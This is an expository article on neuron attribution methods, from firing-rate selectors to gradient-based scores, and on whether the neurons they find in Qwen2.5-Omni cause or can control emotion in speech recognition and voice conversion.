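# Neuron Attribution in Large Models: Are the Neurons It Finds Causes, and Can They Control Emotion in Speech?

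## Neurons in models that hear and speak

Neuron attribution ranks the units inside a neural network by how closely each one is associated with something the network does. Researchers first did this by hand. In 2015 and 2016, they examined recurrent networks unit by unit and found some units that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). By 2019, others had automated the search. In 2026, two papers led from Johns Hopkins University applied the method to emotion in speech in audio-language models, which take speech as input and answer in text or speech.

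Suppose a neuron in such a model is more active when the recording is of an angry voice than when the speaker is happy, sad or calm. Someone could mean three quite different things by calling it an anger neuron:

1. It is a correlate of anger. Over some collection of recordings, the neuron is active more often on the angry clips than on the rest. Anyone can settle this by recording activations, without touching the model.
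2. It is a cause of the answer "angry". Keep the recording, the prompt and the model's weights fixed, change only this neuron's value, and the model answers "angry" more or less often than before. For the neuron to matter to anger in particular, the same change also has to leave the other emotions mostly alone.
3. It is a control. Turning the neuron up or down (in practice, a whole set of neurons) moves the behaviour in a predictable direction, by an amount that grows with the adjustment, on recordings that played no part in choosing the set, and at a tolerable cost to everything else the model does.

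A neuron whose activity correlates with an emotion does not necessarily cause the model's answer. Angry people tend to be loud, so a neuron that follows loudness will look like an anger neuron in any collection where the angry clips are the loudest, even though the model may reach its answer by another route. A neuron may also respond to anger itself but have no effect on the answer, because later layers don't use its output or other neurons contribute the same thing. Barez and colleagues give a similar caution about research from 2016 to 2019, which built a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. They say that researchers need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of that information.

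Even neurons that cause a behavior may not be useful for controlling it. A model may need certain neurons to answer "angry", but increasing their activity may do nothing or have a different effect. An effect found in one corpus of actors recorded in a studio may also disappear on podcasts.

The papers on speech go beyond finding neurons to using them for control. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, describe their neurons as "a controllable handle rather than being mere correlates". Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, ask whether small sets of neurons can serve as "a practical control interface". The wider literature does not always separate claims about correlation, causation and control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues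 (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, criticise researchers for often blurring diagnosis and intervention, yet they define locating as identifying the causal components of a behaviour. A ranking based on activity alone can identify only candidates for those components.

### From a recording to an answer

Both speech studies use Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Anyone can download its weights, which researchers need to record or alter its neurons. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's architecture.

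The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second and turns it into a mel-spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder converts this into a sequence of vectors, one for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, so a three-second clip becomes about 75 vectors. The encoder began as a copy of the one in Whisper-large-v3, a speech-recognition model. It has 32 layers, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face for a model built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

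The audio vectors then enter a language-model decoder alongside the words of the prompt. This decoder, which the Qwen Team call the Thinker, is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a question such as "which emotion is this?", the process can stop once the Thinker has produced its text. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Omni* documentation shows how to load the Thinker alone for text-only use.

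The model speaks through a second transformer, the Talker, which receives the Thinker's internal vectors together with the text tokens and produces audio tokens. Other networks turn these into a spectrogram and then a waveform. The Talker starts before the text is complete, so it has to determine the tone of voice early. According to the Qwen Team, the Thinker's vectors implicitly carry that tone. If so, the Thinker is a sensible place to look for neurons that shape emotion in the output as well as neurons that respond to it in the input.

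### What one neuron contributes

Inside the decoder, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. Leaving out the normalisation steps, Zhang and colleagues write the update as

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from other positions, such as the audio frames. The feed-forward block (often called the "MLP") processes each position separately and contains the neurons in question. Every block only adds its output to the stream, so a single neuron's contribution is well defined at the point where it enters.

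Qwen2.5-Omni uses a gated version of this block, SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced and which is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). The block multiplies its input by two separate weight matrices to get two long vectors, u and v. It passes u through a smooth function,

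g = SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u)),

which is close to u when u is large and positive, close to zero when u is very negative, and dips to about −0.28 in between. Then it multiplies g and v entry by entry (written ⊙) and applies an output matrix W_o:

output = W_o(g ⊙ v) = Σ g_n · v_n · w_n

Here w_n is column n of W_o, so neuron n adds the fixed vector w_n to the residual stream, scaled by g_n · v_n. Both speech studies record and alter g_n, the gate activation.

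The neuron's output also depends on the other factor, v_n. If g_n is 2, the neuron adds w_n when v_n is 0.5 and subtracts w_n when v_n is −0.5, even though the gate activation is the same. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an example of how the two factors can work together. The gate of one neuron might activate when the next word is likely to be a verb, while v_n measures how far the stream already points towards the word "review". The neuron then strengthens or weakens "review" only when a verb is likely.

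They also describe depletion neurons, which detect a direction in the stream and then remove some of it. Across 12 language models, they found that neurons in early and middle layers tend to reinforce what they detect, while those in later layers tend more towards depletion. One of the 12 was Qwen2.5-7B, and the Thinker started from Qwen2.5 weights. So a late neuron whose gate opens on angry speech could be making the answer "angry" less likely, and its gate activation alone would not rule this out. The selectors in the speech studies, which are scoring rules that rank neurons by their recorded activations, count how often g_n is above zero and do not use v_n or w_n.

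The formula also shows the immediate effect of each intervention. Deactivation sets g_n to zero, which removes the term g_n · v_n · w_n. Amplification multiplies g_n by 1 + α, which adds α times that term. Amplification therefore strengthens whatever the neuron was already doing on that input, whether adding or subtracting, and has almost no effect on a neuron whose gate is near zero.

### How many neurons there are

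The Hugging Face documentation gives default settings that it describes as similar to those of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: 28 decoder layers, a residual stream of 3,584 numbers and a feed-forward width of 18,944. The configuration file of the derived model lists the same three figures for its Thinker. That makes

28 × 18,944 = 530,432 neurons.

The speech studies usually select 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion, which is 2,652 neurons, or about 95 per layer if they were spread evenly. The studies call these sets compact, and they are a small share of the whole, but "the anger neurons" still means more than two thousand units that the experimenters switch together. A result for the set does not show that every neuron in it matters, since a few hundred could produce the entire effect.

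The total excludes the audio encoder, the attention heads and the Talker, which has 24 layers of the same feed-forward width. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their recognition study that the interventions do not fully show how emotional cues are distributed across attention and the fusion of audio with text.

### Why one neuron can carry several concepts

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of input, and researchers call them polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

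*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) develops the best-known explanation, superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction across several neurons and lets the directions overlap a little. For example, two neurons can represent anger as the pattern (0.5, 0.87), a question as (0.5, −0.87) and traffic noise as (−1, 0). To read a concept, the network multiplies the current pattern by that concept's pattern entry by entry, adds the products, and sets a negative total to zero. When only one concept is present, it reads 1 and the other two read 0. In an angry question, the two patterns add up to (1, 0), so anger and question each read only 0.5. If traffic noise is also present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and all three concepts read 0. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is called sparsity,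 and the network can tolerate some interference.

The first neuron has the same value, 0.5, for anger and for a question. A researcher who compared angry clips with clips of traffic would call it an anger neuron, but switching it off would also damage the handling of questions.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. Superposition may explain only some of the polysemantic neurons that researchers see. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random initialisation alone can produce polysemantic neurons, even when there are more neurons than features. A model with half a million neurons may therefore still have polysemantic ones.

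Single neurons can still be useful. Elhage and colleagues found both polysemantic and single-concept neurons in their small models, though they were much less sure that the detailed geometry of those models would carry over to real ones. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* also cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers held many features in superposition while middle layers had neurons dedicated to high-level features. Theory suggests that rare features are the most likely to share neurons and that frequent ones may get cleaner directions. It is not obvious which group an angry tone of voice belongs to, so researchers have to test each emotion in each model.

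### The two speech tasks

Speech emotion recognition means naming the emotion that a speaker expresses in a recording. If a woman says "You told me it was finished" in a raised, clipped voice, the correct label is anger. The same words in a slow, falling voice might be labelled sadness. In their recognition study, Zhao and colleagues make the task multiple choice. The prompt lists five numbered emotions and asks only for the number of the one expressed in the clip, so blind guessing scores 20% when the emotions are equally common. They reshuffle the numbering for every clip because language models often favour certain options regardless of content, and a bias towards "3" could otherwise be mistaken for sensitivity to anger. The task measures agreement with labels that human annotators chose, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating it as a reliable guide to what a speaker actually feels.

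Emotional voice conversion changes the emotion of a spoken utterance while keeping its words. Given a neutral recording of "The train leaves at nine" and an instruction to make it sad, the model should return the same words in a sad voice. In the conversion study, the source is always neutral speech and the target emotions are happy, angry, sad and surprise. Conversion can fail because the voice stays neutral or because the model refuses, paraphrases or makes something up. A reply such as "I'm afraid we've missed the train" is a failure even if it sounds sad, because the words have changed.

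Conversion is the harder test of control because an intervention must change the emotion in the voice without changing what it says. The decoder also has a different role. Recognition neurons are identified from activity recorded while a model processes someone else's voice, whereas conversion neurons are identified while a model produces its own speech. The architecture doesn't require the two sets to be the same, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether they are at the end of the recognition study.

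## Selecting neurons by how often they fire

Both speech studies rank neurons by counting. The experimenters run the model on examples of known emotions, record every gate activation, and check at which token positions it is above zero. A neuron "fires" at those positions. Its firing rate for emotion e is

P_n(e) = K_n(e) / T(e)

where T(e) is the number of token positions in all the examples of that emotion and K_n(e) is the number at which neuron n fires. If 200 angry clips take up 25,000 positions and the neuron fires at 7,500 of them, its firing rate for anger is 0.30. Five emotions give five numbers per neuron, and the four selectors use nothing else.

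Xiutian Zhao, the first author of both speech studies, had already used this procedure on models that take images and text. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Zhao, Choenni and colleagues point out that zero is a natural cut-off because SiLU keeps the sign of its input, so the gate activation g_n is positive exactly when u_n is.

The count doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires at 40% of positions in both calm and angry speech, but when it fires, its gate is around 0.2 for calm speech and around 3 for angry speech. Its contribution to the residual stream could be fifteen times larger for anger, but comparing firing rates can't reveal the difference. In the conversion study, Zhao and colleagues also stored moments of the activations, such as averages, but none of their selectors uses them.

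### Which positions count

In the recognition study, Zhao and colleagues don't count special markers or padding, the filler that makes inputs equal in length. They mention no other exclusions, so the words of the prompt presumably count along with the audio. The culture study explicitly counts both text and image positions. The conversion study counts everything the model computes during generation, without separating text from audio.

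Pooling positions like this can create differences that have nothing to do with emotion. Suppose a neuron fires at 40% of audio positions and 10% of prompt positions, whatever the speaker feels. With a 50-token prompt and three-second angry clips (75 audio positions each), its rate for anger is (30 + 5) / 125 = 0.28. If the sad clips last six seconds, its rate for sadness is (60 + 5) / 200 = 0.325. The neuron now looks slightly tuned to sadness, though its firing depends only on whether a position is audio. Counting only audio positions fixes this, but using the same number of clips for each emotion doesn't, because the clips can still differ in length.

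### Keeping only the successes

The recognition study counts activations only on clips that the unmodified model labels correctly. When the model mistakes an angry clip for a happy one, its activations partly reflect the mistake, and adding them to the anger count would make the emotions harder to tell apart.

Conversion can go wrong in more ways, so Zhao and colleagues apply two checks to it. A separate speech emotion recognition model has to label the output with the target emotion, and the word error rate (substitutions, deletions and insertions, divided by the number of words in the original) has to be at most 0.15. "The train leaves at nine" has five words, so one wrong word gives 0.20 and the conversion fails. The second check uses the text that the model produces alongside its speech, so it would miss a word that is correct in the text but garbled in the audio.

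Filtering keeps only the clips that the model got right, and in those the labeled emotion always matches the model's answer. A neuron that responds to angry voices will therefore have much the same profile as one that becomes active only after the model has reached the answer "angry". The clips that the model got wrong could be used to distinguish the two, but the filter removes them.

The remaining clips are also likely to be the easy ones. If a model recognises shouted anger but misses cold anger, its "anger neurons" will be neurons for shouted anger. In conversion, the remaining outputs are those the judge accepts, so any quirk of the judge affects which neurons are selected.

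Some emotions have far fewer correctly labelled clips than others. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, the three models in the recognition study correctly labelled only 202 to 210 of the happy clips available for selection, so Zhao and colleagues used at most 200 clips per emotion.

The shortage is much worse in conversion. Most conversion experiments use up to 50 successes per emotion, drawn from 1,200 neutral recordings. On the test recordings, emotion2vec+large, a model built for speech emotion recognition, detected anger in 0.13% of Qwen2.5-Omni's attempts at an angry voice. Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger audio-language model, detected it in 10.93%. At those rates, 1,200 recordings would yield about two angry successes under the first judge and about 130 under the second, before the check on the words removes any. Zhao and colleagues describe the filter's judge only as a held-out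 speech emotion recognition model, which fits emotion2vec+large better. If that was the judge, the anger neurons may have been selected using only a handful of recordings, and Zhao and colleagues found that even ten successes per emotion gave unstable results.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the selection using conversions that human listeners had judged successful. On average, only 21% of the neurons matched those from the automatic filter, from 36% for anger to 13% for surprise. Chance would give about 0.5%, so the two filters pick up something in common, and the neurons they select are spread similarly across the layers. The paper doesn't report the overlap between two samples filtered by the same judge, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the change of judge and how much from small samples.

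### Four ways to score a neuron

Each selector turns the firing rates into a ranking, and the experimenters then take the top 0.5%.

**Firing rate** (LAP in the papers) uses the rate for the target emotion directly:

score = P_n(e)

**Firing entropy** (LAPE) first converts a neuron's rates into shares that add up to 1, then measures how evenly they are spread:

s_n(e) = P_n(e) / Σ P_n(e′)

H_n = −Σ s_n(e) · log s_n(e)

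A neuron's entropy is 0 if it fires for only one emotion and log 5, or about 1.61, if it fires equally often for all five. The selector picks neurons with low entropy.

**Mean deviation** (MAD) measures how far the rate for the target emotion is from the neuron's average over all emotions:

score = |P_n(e) − mean of P_n|

**Contrastive margin** takes the neuron's highest rate minus its second-highest, and credits the result only to the emotion with the highest rate:

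score = P_n(highest) − P_n(second-highest), if e is the highest

The following table applies these rules to four invented neurons, with anger as the target. The firing-rate score is simply the rate for anger.

| Invented neuron | Rate for anger | Rate for each of the other four | Entropy | Mean deviation | Contrastive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards anger | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.48 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
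| Almost always on | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Almost silent | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 1.10 | 0.0028 | 0.0035 |
| Quieter for anger | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.55 | 0.16 | none |

Selecting by firing rate picks the neuron that is almost always on, even though anger barely changes it. In a real model, the neurons that fire most often for anger will mostly be the ones that fire most often for sadness too, so this rule tends to select nearly the same set for every emotion. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) describes a similar problem with a related rule, which selects neurons whose activation stays above zero throughout every sentence of a language. Those sets were large and overlapped across languages.

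Entropy selects the almost silent neuron. It fires at 1 position in 250 for anger and 1 in 2,000 for everything else, so anger gets two-thirds of its total. In the earlier example, it fires at 100 of the 25,000 angry positions, and a couple of unusual clips could account for all of them. Entropy also gives each neuron a single score, regardless of the target emotion. A low score means that the neuron is selective but doesn't show for which emotion, so the experimenters need another step to assign it to one.

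To exclude neurons that rarely fire, the conversion study adds an activity threshold: a neuron's firing rate for at least one emotion must exceed a set percentile of all firing rates in the model. From the remaining neurons, it takes those with the lowest entropy, up to five times the number it will finally select. This pool holds up to 13,260 neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni at a selection rate of 0.5%. The study then selects the neurons in the pool that fire most often for the target emotion. The recognition paper describes no such threshold.

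Such a threshold removes the neuron that almost never fires, but it can also remove useful ones. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes the entropy method as highly dependent on its thresholds, and sets them at firing rates of 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B. With a threshold that high, the only neuron left in the table would be the one that fires almost all the time, so selecting by entropy would give the same result as selecting by firing rate.

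Entropy may not affect the selection much after the threshold either. The culture study set its threshold at the 95th percentile. If the conversion study did the same, and the same neurons fire often under every emotion, about 5% of all neurons would pass. The pool holds 2.5% of all neurons, so about half of those that pass would enter it, and the final selection would depend on firing rate.

Mean deviation gives 0.16 both to the neuron that fires more for anger and to the one that fires less for it, because the absolute value discards the direction. That is reasonable for finding neurons that respond to anger in some way. It is less suited to control, because amplifying the selected neurons would strengthen those that fire less for anger along with those that fire more.

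The contrastive margin selects the neuron that leans towards anger rather than the quieter one. The recognition study calls this rule ConAct, and the conversion study calls it CAS. For every emotion except a neuron's top one, ConAct assigns a score of 0 and CAS assigns minus infinity, but both select the same neurons as long as enough neurons have a positive margin for each emotion.

Mean deviation and the contrastive margin also treat shared neurons differently. A neuron that follows loudness, for example, might fire at 0.30 for both anger and surprise and at 0.05 for the other three emotions. Its average is 0.15, so its mean deviation is 0.15 for both anger and surprise, nearly as high as the best score in the table, but its margin is zero. The margin therefore produces a separate set of neurons for each emotion, which makes the sets' effects easier to compare, but it leaves out neurons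 that the model may need for two emotions.

All four rules return a full set of neurons for each emotion even if no neuron is sensitive to emotion, because some will still have the largest scores by chance. In the speech experiments, mean deviation and the contrastive margin generally did better than the other two rules, but establishing this required interventions.

### Origins, and an early objection

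The speech papers trace mean deviation to two 2018 studies of recurrent networks, although neither used that formula. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 models, most of them translators, and looked for neurons (here, units of the recurrent layer) whose activity correlated with that of neurons in other models. They reasoned that whatever several models learn independently is probably important. In an English–Spanish model with 500 such neurons, zeroing the 50 top-ranked ones lowered BLEU, a translation quality score based on overlap with reference translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points.

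A neuron's importance did not guarantee that changing it would control the output. Bau and colleagues then used labels to find neurons that predicted a grammatical property, and set those neurons to new values. Changing a single neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. With five neurons each, the best success rate was 37% for number (singular or plural) and 21% for gender. They suggest that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense is.

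In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) added a method that needs labels from the start. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had two objections to rankings of this kind. One was that researchers usually tested a ranking by how accurately a classifier could predict the property from the top neurons, so a good classifier could make up for a bad ranking. In about half of their 156 test cases, one classifier did better with neurons in random or reversed order than another did with its neurons ranked from best to worst.

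Their second objection applies to the speech studies as well. A classifier or a firing rate can pick up information that the model doesn't use. To find out what a model uses, they argued, researchers have to change the neurons and see whether this changes the property being studied and nothing else in the output. For example, an intervention on tense succeeds if it turns "makes" into "made", but fails if it produces "prepared", because the verb has changed too.

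They ran this test on M-BERT, a multilingual language model, treating each of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output as a neuron. They learned little from zeroing neurons, because in most cases they could zero about 400 in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in later layers, without affecting the predictions. Moving the neurons towards their average values for a different label worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 neurons produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same 50 never did.

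The best ranking also differed between the two kinds of test. Antverg and Belinkov's own method, Probeless, scores a neuron by adding up the differences between its average activations for each pair of labels, so it is closely related to mean deviation. It usually did worse than the other methods in the classifier tests, but it was the most effective for interventions on M-BERT. This gives some support to selectors based on differences between averages. However, Probeless also tended to select neurons that the model used for other purposes. In the Spanish example, a further 12% of predictions went wrong in some other way.

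The entropy rule came next. Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) to find neurons tied to particular languages in models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. Their version already had a threshold to exclude neurons that hardly fire. They set it at the 95th percentile and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). A neuron could belong to several languages at once. Others have since applied the rule to programming languages and used it to manipulate a model's language, as in *Language Arithmetics* (2025). Low entropy doesn't show which property of a language a neuron follows. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses the rule, suggests in its title that the property is the writing system.

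The culture study introduced the contrastive margin because Zhao, Choenni and colleagues worried that mean deviation would favour neurons whose firing simply varies a lot. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found that 12% of neurons had a standard deviation across cultures larger than their average firing rate. This is weaker evidence against mean deviation than it seems. Because a firing rate cannot be negative, a spread that large means that the neuron fires mainly for a minority of the cultures, as a specialised neuron would. In the table above, only the almost silent neuron has such a large spread, and mean deviation already ranks it last. The better reason to use the margin is that it excludes neurons shared between categories.

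Their experiment also shows how later work answers Antverg and Belinkov's second objection. For each of 25 cultural groups, they selected 1% of the neurons, switched them off, and tested the model on questions about that culture and about the others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off neurons chosen by the margin reduced accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on their own culture and 0.6 on other cultures. With neurons chosen by mean deviation, the drops were 4.6 and 1.3 points. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, switching off neurons chosen by entropy reduced accuracy by 4.4 points on their own culture, but did the same on the others. The margin was more selective in that model, but its effect was small, with drops of 1.4 points on the neurons' own culture and 0.6 on others.

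The speech studies use the same comparison, with emotions in place of cultures, to test whether the model uses the selected neurons and whether it uses them specifically for the target emotion. Because this test comes after the ranking, it can reveal bad selections but can't find a neuron that the model relies on but the selector missed, such as one that fires equally often for every emotion but much more strongly for anger. Gradient-based scores try to avoid this problem by estimating each neuron's effect on the output as part of the ranking.

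## Selecting neurons by their estimated effect on the output

A firing rate cannot tell a researcher what would happen if the neuron were missing. The direct way to find out is to take it away and run the model again. Let F be a score of the model's output, such as the probability of the answer "angry", and let a be the neuron's actual value on a particular clip. The neuron's exact effect on that clip is

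effect = F(a) − F(b)

where b is a baseline value and nothing else about the run changes. If the model gives "angry" a probability of 0.80, and this falls to 0.74 with the neuron at its baseline, the effect is 0.06. A neuron that works against the answer has a negative effect.

The simplest baseline is zero, for which the exact effect is the change in the output when one neuron is deactivated. Another option is the neuron's value on a different input, such as the same actor reading the same sentence calmly. A zero baseline measures everything the neuron contributes to the answer, including what it would contribute for any voice, whereas the calm baseline measures only the part that depends on the difference between the two recordings.

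Measuring this for every neuron would take too long. The recognition study used up to 200 clips for each of five emotions, or up to 1,000 in all, and the decoder of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 530,432 neurons. Switching off each neuron in turn on 1,000 clips would take about 530 million runs, or roughly 20 months at ten runs a second.

### The gradient shortcut

A gradient makes it possible to estimate all of these effects at once. Near the actual value a, a smooth function is close to a straight line:

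F(b) ≈ F(a) + F′(a) · (b − a)

Moving the terms around gives

F(a) − F(b) ≈ (a − b) · F′(a)

With a baseline of zero, the estimate is a · F′(a), or activation times gradient. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) uses this derivation to justify its score. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, returns the slope F′ for every neuron in one backward pass. So the 1,000 clips need 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, which take minutes.

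For the gated neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, the estimate also includes the two quantities that firing rates leave out. Neuron n adds g_n · v_n · w_n to the residual stream, so at each token position

g_n · ∂F/∂g_n = g_n · v_n · (w_n · ∇F)

where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the residual stream just after the block. The last factor measures whether moving the stream along w_n raises or lowers the score. Suppose that it is 0.3. A neuron with g_n = 2 and v_n = 0.5 gets an estimated effect of 0.3, and one with g_n = 2 and v_n = −0.5 gets −0.3, although both count as firing. Adding up the estimates over all positions gives the estimated effect of switching the neuron off throughout the clip.

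*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who called it input times gradient. Interpretability researchers later rediscovered it and named it attribution patching, because it approximates activation patching, which replaces a component's value with its value from another input.

### Where the slope misleads

The straight-line approximation fails when F levels off. For example, with F(a) = min(a, 1), a = 3 and a baseline of 0, the exact effect is min(3, 1) − min(0, 1) = 1. But the slope of F at a = 3 is 0, so activation times gradient gives 3 × 0 = 0, even though the neuron is responsible for the entire output.

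Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slope over the whole path from the baseline to the actual value:

IG = (a − b) · ∫₀¹ F′(b + t(a − b)) dt

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. In practice, researchers average the slope over a limited number of points. With 16 evenly spaced points, five fall in the first third, and the estimated score is 3 × 5/16, or about 0.94.

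Language models' scores often level off in this way. When the score is an answer's probability P, its slope with respect to the answer's logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. A clip on which the model is nearly certain therefore adds almost nothing to a ranking based on the gradient of the probability, however much the neurons matter there. Using the difference between two answers' logits as F avoids this particular problem.

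Attention has the same weakness, since attention weights are also probabilities. AtP* (Kramár and colleagues, 2024), a corrected version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention weights instead of relying on their slope. It also addresses cancellation. When a component raises the score along one route through the network and lowers it along another, the two slopes can nearly cancel, leaving mostly error. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked each time, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

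Later repairs change the rules of the backward pass. According to Arora and colleagues, one called GIM softens the attention weights during this pass so that their slopes don't vanish. Several others include a rule for gated blocks. A gated neuron's output is the product g · v, and activation times gradient credits the full product to each of g and v. The rule halves both credits so that they add up to the neuron's actual output.

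For a single neuron, integrated gradients with enough points recovers the exact effect. But varying one neuron at a time would take many passes per neuron, more than measuring the effects exactly. Moving all the neurons along the path together takes fewer passes, but it changes what the scores mean. Suppose the output depends on two neurons as F(a, b) = min(a + b, 1), and both are at 1. Removing either one leaves F unchanged, so each has an exact effect of 0, but removing both lowers F by 1. Integrated gradients along the joint path gives each neuron a score of 0.5.

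Neither answer is wrong, but 0.5 is more useful to someone who plans to switch off two thousand neurons together. Ranking neurons by their exact individual effects would miss both neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account would require intervening on every possible subset of components, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n components.

### From facts to the neurons behind them

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Damai Dai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to individual neurons to find those behind particular facts. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they started with several sentences that express it with the answer missing. For each sentence, F is the probability of the right word. They raised the neurons' values from zero to their actual values in steps, added up the slopes of F, and kept the neurons that scored highly on most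 of the sentences. This removed neurons that respond only to a particular wording. In BERT, an early language model, they found a few neurons per fact, mostly in the later layers. Other researchers have disputed whether those neurons store the facts.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, wanted a score that needs no gradient at all. A language model converts the last residual stream into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. They apply the same conversion partway through the model, once without the neuron's contribution and once with it:

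score = log p(answer | x_mid + contribution) − log p(answer | x_mid)

A neuron scores highly if adding its vector to the stream at that point makes the right word more likely. Yu and Ananiadou score neurons by the increase in log probability because the probability itself hardly rises until late in the model. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, ranking by the increase in probability selected neurons only from layer 23 onwards. Ranking by the increase in log probability also selected neurons from layers 17 to 22.

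They compared this score with seven others that also need only a forward pass. They tested 1,350 sentences on GPT2-large and 3,141 on Llama-7B, with answers that were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten top-ranked feed-forward neurons. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the right word fell from 21.5% to 9.2% when they ranked neurons by their score, but rose slightly, to 22.9%, when they chose the neurons with the largest activations. In GPT2-large, it fell from 7.1% to 3.4% with their score and rose to 8.6% with the largest activations. They suggest this is because strongly active neurons may be promoting competing words.

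The score measures how much a neuron directly pushes the output towards the answer, so it misses any effect the neuron has through later layers. For example, a neuron in an early layer might detect a tense voice and activate a later neuron that writes "angry", without itself pushing the stream towards any particular word. Yu and Ananiadou call the later kind value neurons and the earlier kind query neurons. To find query neurons, they start from the value neurons and take the input weights that determine when each one activates. They then compute the dot product of these weights and the vector that an earlier neuron adds to the stream. The larger the result, the more the earlier neuron helps to activate the later one.

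Zeroing 100 feed-forward and 200 attention value neurons per sentence lowered the correct word's probability by over 99% in both models, and zeroing 1,000 query neurons in shallow layers lowered it by about 95%. Zeroing the same numbers of random neurons lowered it by 0.14% and 1.1%, respectively.

However, Yu and Ananiadou chose new neurons for every sentence. In Llama-7B, only 14% of the top 300 value neurons and 5% of the top 300 query neurons recurred in more than half of the sentences about one type of knowledge. A control for anger needs one fixed set of neurons that works on every recording, and the large effects above don't show that such a set exists. They also list as a limitation that they did not compare their method with gradient-based or causal methods.

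The distinction between value and query neurons matters for speech because the model answers the recognition task with an option number, and the numbering changes with every clip. On a clip where "angry" is option 3, the value neurons would be the ones that produce the answer "3", which have nothing to do with anger. Averaged over many clips, they would score about the same for every emotion, so comparing emotions would remove them. The neurons that carry information about the emotion itself would mostly be query neurons.

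Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, also object to scoring neurons in isolation. Their method, HONES, is for models that take images and text, and it uses no gradients either. It first identifies the attention heads that matter for a task, then ranks feed-forward neurons by what they add to the residual stream given those heads. They argue that if the ranking ignores the heads, neurons that serve several tasks add noise to it. In experiments on four tasks and two models, HONES identified task-critical neurons better than existing methods, and rescaling those neurons improved performance.

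### Culture neurons, with the confounds taken out

Yamamoto and colleagues give the fullest example of activation times gradient in a model of modern scale. They looked for neurons that help text models answer questions about everyday life in 16 cultures, such as what preschool children in the UK commonly eat as a snack. They take the gate value before the SiLU function as the neuron's value. Setting this to zero also sets the gate activation to zero, because SiLU(0) = 0. They also include attention neurons.

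For each question, F is P, the probability of the correct option, and a neuron's score is the highest value of activation times gradient at any token position. The neuron's total score is the sum over 12,701 questions, with each question weighted by P. The gradient of P contains the factor P(1 − P), so a question counts in proportion to P²(1 − P), other things being equal. This peaks at P = 2/3 and is close to zero for very easy questions, where P is close to 1. Because the score uses the highest value instead of the sum over positions, it no longer estimates the effect of switching the neuron off at every position. A neuron that helps at one token and does harm at five others can still rank highly.

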